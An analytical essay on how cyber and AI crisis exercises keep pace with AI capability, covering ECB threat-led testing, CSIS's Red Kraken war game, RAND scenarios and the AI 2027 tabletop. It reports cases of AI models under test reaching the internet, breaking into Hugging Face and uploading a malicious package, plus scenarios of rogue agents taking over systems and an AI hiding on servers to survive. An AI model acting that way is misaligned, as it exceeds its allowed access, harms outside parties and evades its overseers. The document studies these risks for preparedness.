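| Preparation | Up to 6 months | The functions, systems and flags |
| Intelligence and choice of scenarios | 4 to 6 weeks | The attackers, their aims and their methods |
| Test plan | 2 to 3 weeks | The routes of attack |
| Live test | At least 12 weeks | The routes of attack, with approval |
| Reports and joint review | Up to 10 weeks | The lessons, including from attacks nobody tried |
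| Summary and remediation plan | Up to 8 weeks after the test manager has assessed the reports | The firm's defences |

The material stays current largely because the firm signs contracts and agrees on the scope, which can take half a year, before anyone studies the attackers. The intelligence work and a 12-week test then take 18 to 21 weeks in total, during which the AI security institute's cyber horizon would roughly double. If planners instead chose the attackers' abilities at the start of an 18-month process, the horizon would grow 14-fold by the end.

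A test also depends less on what attackers can do today if the control team can give the testers a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, when they run out of time or cannot get in. The ECB introduced leg-ups because real attackers may have months to prepare and no legal limits, but leg-ups are also useful when attackers are improving. A bank whose outer defences hold in a 2026 test can still find out whether its staff would notice an intruder who got past those defences in 2027.

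During the joint review, the ECB also wants the two teams to discuss what the testers could have achieved with more time and resources. AI gives attackers more of both, so the teams can consider future capability without a forecast. The testers know where they gave up for lack of time, and the defenders can start there.

### What a threat-led test costs

The ECB gives no price for a test, but the staffing rules on EUR-Lex give some idea of the cost. They require a red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. Together they must have worked on at least five similar tests. The intelligence company needs a manager with five years' experience and a colleague with two. Firms may make exceptions if they take steps to reduce the extra risk. All these people work for months on one firm, alongside its own control team.

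The ECB says it treats three years as the normal interval because of the cost and resources involved. It describes the tests as "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". A firm that tests only once every three years therefore tests itself against current methods for about three months in every 36. Authorities can legally require more frequent tests, and a marked jump in what AI can do for attackers would be a good reason to use that power.

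Firms can share some of the cost. The ECB recommends that each country produce a general report on threats to its financial sector. Every intelligence company can use the report as a starting point, and its authors can update it as new attackers appear. AI planners could easily copy this arrangement. One organisation could maintain a dated description of AI capabilities, and each ministry would then only need to work out what it means for its own plans.

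### Scenario X

Intelligence reports mostly describe attacks that people have already seen. Before an attack can appear in one, the victim has to notice it, investigators have to work out the method, and someone has to share the findings, which can take a long time. US officials believe that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, spent years quietly getting into American infrastructure, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). An intelligence report from early in that period would probably have omitted the group's work.

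The ECB tells intelligence companies not to rely on historical data alone and to consider what each attacker is likely to do next. It also allows one scenario, known as scenario X, to use methods that specialists expect but that nobody has yet seen in a real attack. Under the detailed EU rules, as Springlex (2025) reproduces them, the threat may be "potentially fictive". The testers can leave the details open until the live phase. If the firm did not choose a scenario X at the start, they can turn another scenario into one during the test, with the agreement of the control team and the test manager.

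If a bank's intelligence report describes criminals who spend weeks breaking into one company at a time, a scenario X could instead assume an AI agent that tries many ways into the bank at once, during the night. Human testers can partly imitate this by preparing several attacks in advance and starting them together, since the ECB allows them to run scenarios in parallel. The bank would learn whether its night staff can decide which of ten alarms matters most, a lesson that does not depend on exactly how good the agent is.

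At most one of the chosen scenarios may be a scenario X. Without a limit, testers could invent attacks that no real opponent would attempt, and firms would spend money defending against them. But a limit of one in three may be too strict when attackers' abilities change quickly. A bigger weakness is that scenario X is optional, so a firm can complete a test and then go three more years without facing anything beyond what its attackers have already done or seem about to do.

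Intelligence companies also look for attackers with a motive, and an AI accident has none. *Red Kraken*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, describes such a case. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had found internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation, combined stolen credentials with unknown software flaws, and broken into Hugging Face, a popular online platform for AI developers. The models did this to complete the test. Someone ranking Hugging Face's enemies by intent would not have listed a company evaluating its own product. Testers can use Scenario X to include events like this, because the ECB accepts that a scenario can be very relevant to a firm without coming from a known threat.

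### Catalogues of attack techniques

Security staff also use shared catalogues of attacker behaviour, which let them update one part of a scenario without changing the rest. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains the most widely used one, ATT&CK, and publishes new versions regularly. ATT&CK separates an attacker's immediate aim (a tactic) from the general way of achieving it (a technique) and the specific ways known groups have done so (procedures). The ECB requires intelligence companies to use the latest version when they develop scenarios.

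In one of the ECB's examples, a state-backed group wants to steal sensitive documents. The tactic is to get data out of the network, the technique is to automate the transfer, and the procedures come from two known pieces of malicious software. If defenders learn to block both pieces of software, the exercise planner can replace the procedures or choose another technique for the same tactic. The group, its motive, the documents and the decisions the bank's managers must make about customers and regulators all stay the same.

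MITRE's other catalogue, ATLAS, does the same for attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document so that an AI assistant will follow them. ATLAS includes methods that researchers have demonstrated as well as ones that criminals have used, so it should lag less behind new developments than a list of only real attacks would.

Both catalogues describe kinds of action but do not measure how fast or how widely an attacker can carry them out, which limits their use for AI scenarios. Defense One notes that advanced AI tools can help hackers work faster, automate more of an attack and target more systems at once. An agent that used only long-known techniques, but did in an hour what used to take a skilled team a week, would match existing entries exactly. A planner could update every technique and still give the defenders a week that they would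 not have. Scenarios therefore need separate assumptions for the attack's speed, its scale and the skill it requires, each with its own date.

### AI in cyber exercises

CISA held two tabletop exercises about AI in 2024. In June, experts from government and industry discussed how they would respond to a security incident involving an AI system. In September, a larger group worked through an incident in the financial sector. CISA used what it learned to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies should share information about such incidents.

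In these exercises, AI was mainly a potential target for attackers. The playbook has aged better than a description of 2024's attacks would have, because it covers who should tell whom, and what they should pass on. It is less useful on timing. A partner's warning that takes two days to arrive is helpful if the attackers need weeks, but useless if they need hours.

By July 2026, CSIS had used an AI agent as the attacker in a tabletop exercise for members of two committees of the US House of Representatives. The scenario opens in the summer of 2027. China holds a huge military exercise that cuts Taiwan off, and American intelligence detects preparations for cyberattacks on the ports and railways that US forces would need. The lawmakers played the US government, and the agent, Red Kraken, played China. CSIS had trained it on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber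 operations.

Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports, freight rail and airports, and five concerned AI and data, such as stolen credentials, misinformation and prompt injection. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent. Over three moves, Red Kraken first attacked West Coast ports, causing three to five days of disruption. It then added logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers with the military, and finally targeted the data that AI tools use to schedule cargo. CSIS concluded that China could gain most by delaying and confusing the Americans, without doing permanent damage.

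An opponent that reacts improves on a fixed list of injects because participants cannot succeed by guessing what the planners wrote, and the organisers can add new operations to the agent's training data without rewriting the exercise. But an agent trained on documented operations is tied to the past, as an intelligence report is. Red Kraken could also only shift its effort between the ten targets the designers chose, not add new ones.

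CSIS wrote that the game showed how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing. Nobody outside the Chinese government can check that claim, since there is no record of what Beijing would have done with the same tokens. We also can't learn much about AI from Red Kraken's choices. It had seen where the defenders put their tokens and needed to get through at only a few of ten places, and a human player would have had the same advantage.

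The capability assumption was at least explicit. CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026), which announced the event, describes a scenario in which China has obtained AI at the level of Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic unveiled in early April 2026. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) describes the same premise. Naming a model gives participants a concrete reference point, and the committee's members had watched a demonstration of Mythos in May.

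Naming a model also lets others check whether the assumption fits the scenario's date, and here it probably doesn't. The organisers put a model from spring 2026 into a crisis set in July 2027. Michael McCaul, the Republican who led the members' participation, said that China was three to five months behind the United States. If that gap held, China in July 2027 would have the AI that American companies had reached between February and April 2027, 10 to 12 months after Mythos. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, that AI's cyber horizon would be four to six times as long as Mythos's. McCaul's figure is one politician's estimate and the trend may not last, so the true multiple could be smaller or larger, but the assumed model is fairly clearly too weak for the scenario's date.

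The error may have made little difference to the exercise. CSIS does not explain how Mythos-level AI affected the rules, and a token placed on freight rail would look the same if the attack used a much better system. AI might have its largest effect on how many attacks China could run at once and how quickly the Americans had to respond. The exercise could simply have repeated the last move with twice as many Chinese tokens and half as much time to decide.

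In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a simulation of a different kind of crisis in *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*. Its organisers urged Washington to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without setting off open war. Lawmakers who had played only the July game would have practised for a large, visible military operation. Those who attended both would at least know that the first sign of trouble might be a failing public service rather than the arrival of ships.

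### What organisers have shown to work

Organisers can show that cyber exercises find weaknesses, but evidence that taking part helps people respond better to a real attack is much harder to find. In 2023, Vykopal and colleagues searched a database of peer-reviewed computing and engineering papers and found 140 candidates, of which 14 dealt with tabletop exercises for IT operations or security and met their other criteria. Only three of the 14 addressed how to assess participants. Six evaluated the exercise itself, but none reported using a specific research method. In two of the six, the evaluation consisted of participants' reflections and a discussion with the organisers afterwards.

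The review covers only academic work published up to July 2023, so better studies may exist elsewhere. One of its 14 papers offers a method that organisers could use, in which observers score each team on five measures, such as how timely, accurate and complete its actions were. This would replace participants' opinions with a record of their performance, though only in an exercise and against an attack the planners had imagined.

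Some of the same papers also cover how to keep scenarios current. In one, researchers used machine learning to write scenarios from a collection of articles about real incidents. This method is quick but can only recombine what journalists have already covered. Another paper suggested that participants should bring their own unsolved problems, and that the planner should not simplify them beforehand. These problems reflect participants' current work, but staff who have not encountered an AI-enabled attack are unlikely to suggest one.

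After the July war game, McCaul said that Taiwan was "ill-prepared" both militarily and in cybersecurity, but the players had been defending American transport, not Taiwan. The game used AI agents, and CSIS, which built it, recommended that Congress pay for more games of this kind and pass several cybersecurity bills. These may be good ideas, but a single game, in which one group played three moves, cannot show that any of the bills would have changed the outcome.

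Threat-led tests provide much stronger evidence about an organisation's defences, because the defenders do not know that the attack is a test. The reports list the flags that the red team reached, the routes that failed and the actions that the blue team noticed, all supported by computer logs. A bank's directors therefore do not have to rely on staff's opinions about whether they would spot an intruder. Outsiders learn little, because the ECB restricts who can see the reports to avoid helping real attackers. However, the ECB asks each authority to look for common weaknesses across its tests and share them in a suitable form.

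Even a bank with full access to its own results would struggle to tell whether it had improved, because its next test, three years later, will use different scenarios based on different attackers with better tools. If the testers reach more flags, the defences may have got worse or the attacks may have got harder to stop. The bank could separate the two by asking the testers to repeat one old attack alongside the new ones. Stopping the old attack would show that the repairs had worked, and failing to stop a new one would show what the bank still had to learn to defend against.

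That still would not show whether keeping an exercise up to date is worth the money. To find out, a bank would have to train some of its security teams on a refreshed scenario and others on last year's, then give them all the same unannounced test. Phishing training, which teaches staff to recognise fraudulent emails, has been tested in field trials of roughly this kind. Banks that must pay for a live test every three years are already paying for the expensive part of such an experiment.

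## Reports from AI wargames and tabletop exercises

Nobody has run an experiment of that kind on an AI exercise. Most of what outsiders know about AI wargames and tabletop exercises comes from the people who designed and ran them, and from a few players. Their accounts describe fairly well which capability assumption the organisers chose and how players responded, but contain much less about whether the assumption was right or what players still believed a year later.

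### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising has one of the longest published records of any AI wargame. Its designers started with a free-form role-play in 2018 and gave it firmer rules in 2019. According to a page about the game by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State wanted decision-makers to test their own assumptions about how AI might develop. The game has five versions for different audiences, including an online role-play and an educational board game.

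Players usually form four teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The teams compete to develop what the designers call radically transformative AI. They advance along a technology tree, a device from strategy games in which a team must reach each level before trying for the next. The designers reduced the tree to two lanes of levels.

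AI gets stronger as the teams climb the tree, so players deal with several capability levels in one afternoon, and a wrong forecast of when a capability will arrive does little damage. But the designers choose the order of capabilities in advance. If they had placed skilled hacking high on the tree, players would have met it late, although it actually arrived sooner than most forecasters expected.

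*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent party held structured interviews with the three lead facilitators about what they had seen. According to Axios, players who think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI, and the developers say this concern has grown over time. Axios also reports that misinformation and bias cause problems well before AI becomes very powerful.

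The core rules and materials changed little over the four years. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, AI's time horizon grew about 95-fold between the first and last of these games. The facilitators admit that they were unprepared for the pace of progress they had been modelling.

That admission matters more to a planner than most of the findings about strategy. The facilitators had watched AI advance quickly in dozens of games, and the real advance still surprised them. Perhaps they had learned what order events might come in but had no reason to change when they expected them. If so, a player who attends once is unlikely to do better. Still, there is a fair argument for keeping the rules fixed, because if the designers had changed the game every year, they could not have told whether a rise in military action came from the players or the new rules.

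### RAND's "Day After" exercises

In a "Day After" exercise, participants face a future crisis, decide what to do, and then consider what should have been done to prepare for it. RAND researchers developed the method, and RAND used it in the influenza exercises with 14 countries that Dausey and Moore reported. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. RAND expects the US government to make much of its AGI policy in response to crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain to legislate for in advance.

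*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical session, which lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, who need no preparation. They often play members of the US National Security Council, with the facilitator as National Security Advisor. In the first turn, an expert briefs them on an unfolding crisis, and they discuss aims and options. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they decide again. The facilitator then asks them to reconsider their first response. In some sessions, they also work backwards to what could have prevented the crisis or limited the harm. It is odd that RAND treats this last step as optional, because it distinguishes the method from an ordinary tabletop exercise.

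The scenarios take place 12 to 18 months after the date of play. RAND tells participants to assume that technology and geopolitics have not changed much, and that known vulnerabilities are about as serious as they are today, unless the scenario specifies otherwise. Setting the date relative to the day of play is an easy way to keep a scenario in the future, but assuming that little else changes is riskier. At the UK AI Security Institute's latest doubling time, AI's time horizon on cyber tasks would grow between 6-fold and 14-fold over that period. The scenario's writers give the attackers better AI, but unless they also update the defenders' tools, participants will be defending against 2027 attacks with 2026 software. The assumption has some basis, since defenders tend to adopt new tools slowly, but participants may not notice that they are making it.

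Girven, who works on the series at RAND, reported in 2025 that RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, with more than 1,400 player hours. That works out at about 13 people per session. RAND's web page on its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now lists "hundreds" of simulations.

### What AI can do in the RAND scenarios

The Two Moonshots scenario opens with intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading US company asks for government support after crossing a performance threshold that it claims is AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six runs of the scenario. Participants wanted the government to be able to check such claims. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended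 on how each defined AGI.

The scenario gave participants the company's claim rather than a clear capability level, so people at the same table imagined different systems. This is realistic practice for a minister, because a company's claim may be all that a government has at first, but it makes the results hard to interpret. Participants who saw AGI as a lasting advantage for whoever got there first favoured a more aggressive response, and it is unclear whether they would have done so if the briefing had described what the system could do.

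In the Viral Uplift scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) summarises ten exercises with 119 participants. The recommendations depended partly on whether AI is a "game changer" for biological threats or merely makes existing ones worse, which participants evidently did not all consider settled. But their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be useful either way and against a natural virus too.

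*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a European version, with sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila based the exercises on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government has publicly backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards as open weights, so anyone can download and run it. The government can put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but that does not affect copies of the second model.

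Planners who base the level on a published assessment can check it against that assessment, and they have a reason to revise it when the next edition comes out. The officials in the sessions had not agreed in advance when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

RAND has other scenarios in the series, including Cyber Surprise, which Girven listed in 2025 as the subject of a future report. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines observations from five tabletop exercises with interviews and a literature review. It examines what business and civil society could do, since private companies carry out most advanced AI research and technical progress is faster than regulation. An exercise with only cabinet members as players can easily leave out these options.

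### Robot Insurgency and the incidents of 2026

Robot Insurgency has the boldest premise of the exercises that can now be compared with events. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a massive cyberattack hits autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators attribute it to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

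The first turn produced the clearest disagreement. Participants said an attack by China would be an act of war and might call for moves to deter China around Taiwan. They would want China in a broad coalition if terrorists were responsible, and would need its rapid help to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. Since the government could hardly do all of these at once, participants wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. They also listed steps that made sense in every case, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres.

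The following year, AI models did break into outside systems on their own initiative. Models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed four more cases between 30 July and 9 September 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explains that it had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

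| | Robot Insurgency | Incidents disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | AI agents, identified after a week | AI models that companies were testing |
| Aim | Unknown | To complete the test |
| Source of the public account | Government investigators | The companies that ran the tests |
| Harm | 26 deaths in Los Angeles and disruption worldwide | Break-ins at outside organisations, and a malicious package in a public repository |

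The scenario was right that AI agents could enter other people's systems without anyone telling them to, which many planners in early 2025 would probably have cut as far-fetched. The timing was also close, since the incidents became public 12 to 18 months after the sessions began, in roughly spring to autumn 2026. However, Smith and colleagues date the first turn to late 2025 or early 2026, less than a year after the runs, so the general 12-to-18-month rule was more accurate than the date they used.

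In other respects participants practised for a different event. They had to work out who the attacker was, but in 2026 the companies disclosed what their models had done. Officials then faced questions that the scenario does not raise, such as how soon a company must tell the victim and whether it may go on testing. The real models were trying to finish a test, which is probably a more mundane aim than participants had in mind when they asked for research on a rogue AI's psychology. A model with that aim might stop when the test ends, but participants had no reason to expect that of the scenario's agents.

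The comparison does not show that Robot Insurgency is too extreme, because a worse event could still follow. But it starts late, as did the UK's Exercise Cygnus, which opened in the seventh week of its simulated pandemic. People are already dead when participants first hear of the attack, and by the second turn the agents are everywhere. A first turn based on a single break-in during a company's test would let officials practise stopping the problem while it is small.

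The FlowGPT exercise now looks more like current events. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports a campaign against South Korean financial organisations, including breaches at two banks. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, a hacker from China allegedly used tools based on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of customers, and asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. As in the exercise, pressure on one company would not have stopped an attacker who could switch to another model.

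*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), reaches a similar conclusion. The researchers also call for tests against active defenders, because AI agents have outgrown the simpler settings of earlier tests. FlowGPT's criminals succeed on a large scale against organisations that are presumably trying to stop them, and that part of the premise has less support.

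### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, also runs a tabletop exercise set in that scenario. Its *About Us* page describes more than 30 runs, each for eight to 14 people over four hours. Players have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise starts in April 2027, when a US company has just built a "superhuman coder" and China has stolen a copy. The organisers chose this moment because it is the last point in their scenario that feels to them close to a robust prediction. They expect major governments to consider extreme moves after that.

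In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a simulation with about a dozen people in the room. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and his character became more capable in each one, including at training still more powerful AI. The scenario set the speed of this progress, but the organisers draw the AI's goals at random from a range that includes good, harmful and mixed ones. Adler rolled dice and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival above doing what was right for humanity.

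Using dice to decide how safe the AI is separates assumptions about its safety from assumptions about its capability, which most exercises combine. Participants know roughly how capable the AI will be, but they have to decide whether to trust it, as a government would. Organisers can also replay the same level of capability with a safer or more dangerous AI.

The AI is only as clever as the person playing it. Adler points out that a real superintelligence could think of better plans than his. The exercise therefore probably understates what the AI could do in the final rounds, unless the facilitator grants its moves more success than the player's plan deserves, in which case the result depends on the facilitator's judgement.

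*About Us* reports that most runs end in superintelligence, that every run has included cyberattacks, and that a few have escalated to world war. The superintelligence result follows largely from the design, since the exercise opens late in a race and AI improves on a schedule. The organisers also run variants, which show how much the outcome depends on the starting conditions. In one game, an unusually cautious and competent US government negotiated an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the cautious and competent government but had far less leverage, and the AIs won easily. This compares only one game of each variant, so the difference may partly reflect who was playing.

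The exercise and the *AI 2027* scenario are not independent either. More than a dozen earlier exercises informed the scenario, which now sets the exercise's starting point and pace. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem.

Estimates of when the exercise's starting situation would arrive have shifted. The forecasters' own grading of *AI 2027* implies that the situation it describes for April 2027 would arrive between about December 2027 and May 2028, though their medians from November 2026 point to an earlier date. Someone who played in 2025 and remembers "April 2027" has therefore had reason to think it too early, and then perhaps about right. The lesson from what governments failed to do in the first hour after an AI company built a superhuman coder does not depend on the date.

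Other groups have borrowed the exercise. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a session in Warsaw in September 2025 for 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement. In the game, moves by the great powers and shocks to food supplies repeatedly overrode their campaigns, and political crackdowns hampered mass mobilisation, one of their standard tactics. This is a useful warning for the movement if AI develops as the scenario assumes. But the participants came to learn about campaigning, and few of them are likely to have had the background to question the scenario's pace of AI progress rather than accept it as part of the setting.

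### When players have nothing left to do

In some exercises the AI becomes so strong that players' choices stop mattering. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a wargame whose players included well-known AI thinkers and former officials. After the AI went conspicuously rogue, the players agreed internationally to unplug all the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would find a way to win.

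In *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a game designer who attended a preview of The Endgame, a wargame for about 40 people by D. Scott Phoenix, complained that the game master's discretion decided nearly everything because there was no limit on what a team could attempt. Three players who represented the public spent two of the three rounds complaining and then launched some sort of coup, which the game never resolved. Phoenix removed the EU team because its players reportedly found little to do.

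The EU team was bored because the game gave Europe no useful powers, and a weaker AI would not have changed that. The players who pulled the plugs, by contrast, had plenty to do, but too late. For a second version, the designer proposes that the AI team begin as spectators and gain abilities level by level as companies build better models. Players could still change the outcome at the earlier levels, but by about the sixth, only an all-out effort by the whole world could stop the AI, and even that might come too late.

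An exercise that ends without a workable response can still be useful if the organisers plan for that outcome. In Robot Insurgency, many participants thought that an effective response to the spreading agents might be nearly impossible. Under the "Day After" method, participants consider what should already have been in place, so they asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, as well as secure communications and a prearranged channel to China. If a two-hour session ends as soon as participants find that nothing would have worked, they are more likely to conclude that preparation is pointless.

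### Smaller exercises and company planning

*Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes a simulation that the US think tank ran in Washington in April 2025. Participants played bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, then learned of signs of foreign interference and the possibility that China had discovered AGI. One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual". The institute had started the session by presenting its own research on AI risks, so participants knew what kind of trouble to expect before the scenario began.

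That spring, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, held a longer, full-day scenario exercise. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, considers a range of futures. It calls its findings preliminary, but recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios because they are becoming more plausible and could arrive soon. Using a range of scenarios keeps participants from treating one capability level as the forecast, provided they spend substantial time on the less comfortable futures.

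AI companies also run preparedness exercises, but they publish little about them. Curi reported on 9 October 2026 that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises and that the scenarios are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

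Companies have one advantage over every other organiser in this section, because they can base an exercise on models they have not yet released. A ministry working from public information starts several months behind. But according to Curi, much of the company planning concerns how to educate members of Congress, in the hope of influencing the laws they pass after a disaster. Planning for the political consequences does not help a hospital or a power company get through the first day.

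### How far to trust the reports

Most participants in these exercises were already interested in AI. For Robot Insurgency, RAND first looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then widened the search to agencies that AGI might affect, policymakers who had shown an interest, and people whom invitees recommended. Of the 50 participants across four sessions, 33 were analysts at RAND or other research organisations. The other 17 were current or former government staff, and 11 of them attended the same session. The report therefore largely reflects the views of researchers imagining themselves as officials. Officials on duty in a real crisis may know less about AI and be slower to believe that an AI is behind it.

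Exercises also tend to produce findings that organisers have built into the scenario. Smith and colleagues' main finding is that participants need to know quickly who launched an attack, but their exercise withholds that information in the first turn. Shamir and colleagues found that governments need their own means of evaluating AI, but in their exercise the government had to rely on the developer's account of its model. These needs may well be real, but almost any sensible group would have raised them in these sessions, so hearing the same request from four or ten groups adds less evidence than it might seem.

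RAND may run Robot Insurgency again with participants who can identify the attacker quickly, or with better-protected infrastructure, which would be a good remedy. If the participants who can identify the attacker decide much faster, that would support the original finding, but if they argue just as long about China, attribution was not the main obstacle.

Results that the organisers did not build in deserve more weight. In two of the Robot Insurgency sessions, participants raised how the public would react, then disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some needs also recur in scenarios with very different AI. Participants wanted government to be able to assess AI systems itself when a company claimed AGI, when rogue agents attacked, and when criminals misused a commercial model. A weakness that appears at every level of AI capability probably lies in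 the organisation, as with unclear roles in pandemic exercises. RAND wrote all three scenarios, though, so the finding would be more convincing if another designer's exercises also produced it.

Girven describes RAND's goal as "not prediction but preparedness", so it would be unfair to judge its scenarios as forecasts. Participants may still confuse the two. An official who spends two hours dealing with agents that have unknown motives and control factories could easily remember this as what an AI emergency looks like, whatever the facilitator said. The experiments on imagined events give some reason to expect this, but the organisers do not report measuring it. Adler wrote that playing the AI for an afternoon changed how he thinks about AI risk, but players who write about their experience may not be typical.

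RAND presumably still knows who played Robot Insurgency in 2025. It could ask those players how they now expect a serious AI incident to begin, and ask the same of colleagues in their offices who never attended. The two groups would differ in other ways, including their interest in AI, so a difference in their answers would not prove that the game caused it. But if most of the players described a mysterious attack on robots, and most of their colleagues described a company's test that went wrong, RAND would have good reason to rewrite the game's first turn.

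## Published AI scenarios and what readers took from them

RAND can rewrite the first turn of its Robot Insurgency exercise before anyone plays it again. A published scenario is harder to correct, because people keep quoting and remembering the version they read even after its writers change their minds. *AI 2027* is unusually well documented. Its writers have published the forecasts they made before and after it appeared, and have explained in detail how newspapers misreported them.

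### Writing *AI 2027*

Four forecasters wrote the content of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. They explain that they wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and later added a more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises.

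AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that develops a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and, by December, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The scenario gives specific dates and figures because its authors found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. Writing everything out made them notice questions they had missed, and they wanted others to be able to judge years later who had been right.

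They also said they were less confident about events after 2026. Up to then, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research in the story, which they considered much harder to predict. They thought the progress they had fitted into 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. They also considered some details improbable. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the four, recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the kind of goals that the AIs develop in the story, and said that any specific guess about an AI's goals would be unlikely to be right.

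### Why "2027" misled people

When *AI 2027* came out, its title no longer matched the team's median forecasts. In the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (very rapid progress once AI improves itself) had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. Other members had later medians. The team kept 2027 because it was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, and because "it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", with roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

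When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the most likely year (the mode) can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and less than 10% in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, though there is an 80% chance that AGI doesn't arrive that year. The chances add up to only 45% by the end of 2028, so the median falls in mid-2029.

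On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note to the site explaining that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later. Several newspapers still misreported the forecast within the next seven weeks.

The Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", in a story the Irish Examiner republished as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. TechCentral.ie called the forecast a deadline in its headline, *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026). The AI Futures Project replied on 27 January with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, objecting that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied its forecasters were confident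 about 2027. Several outlets had also compared the forecasters' earlier most likely year with a new median, or presented Lifland's estimates as Kokotajlo's.

The post includes the two men's median dates for AGI over the years:

| When they gave the estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begun | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, scenario published | 2028 | 2031 |
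| November 2025, note added | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026, correction posted | December 2030 | January 2035 |

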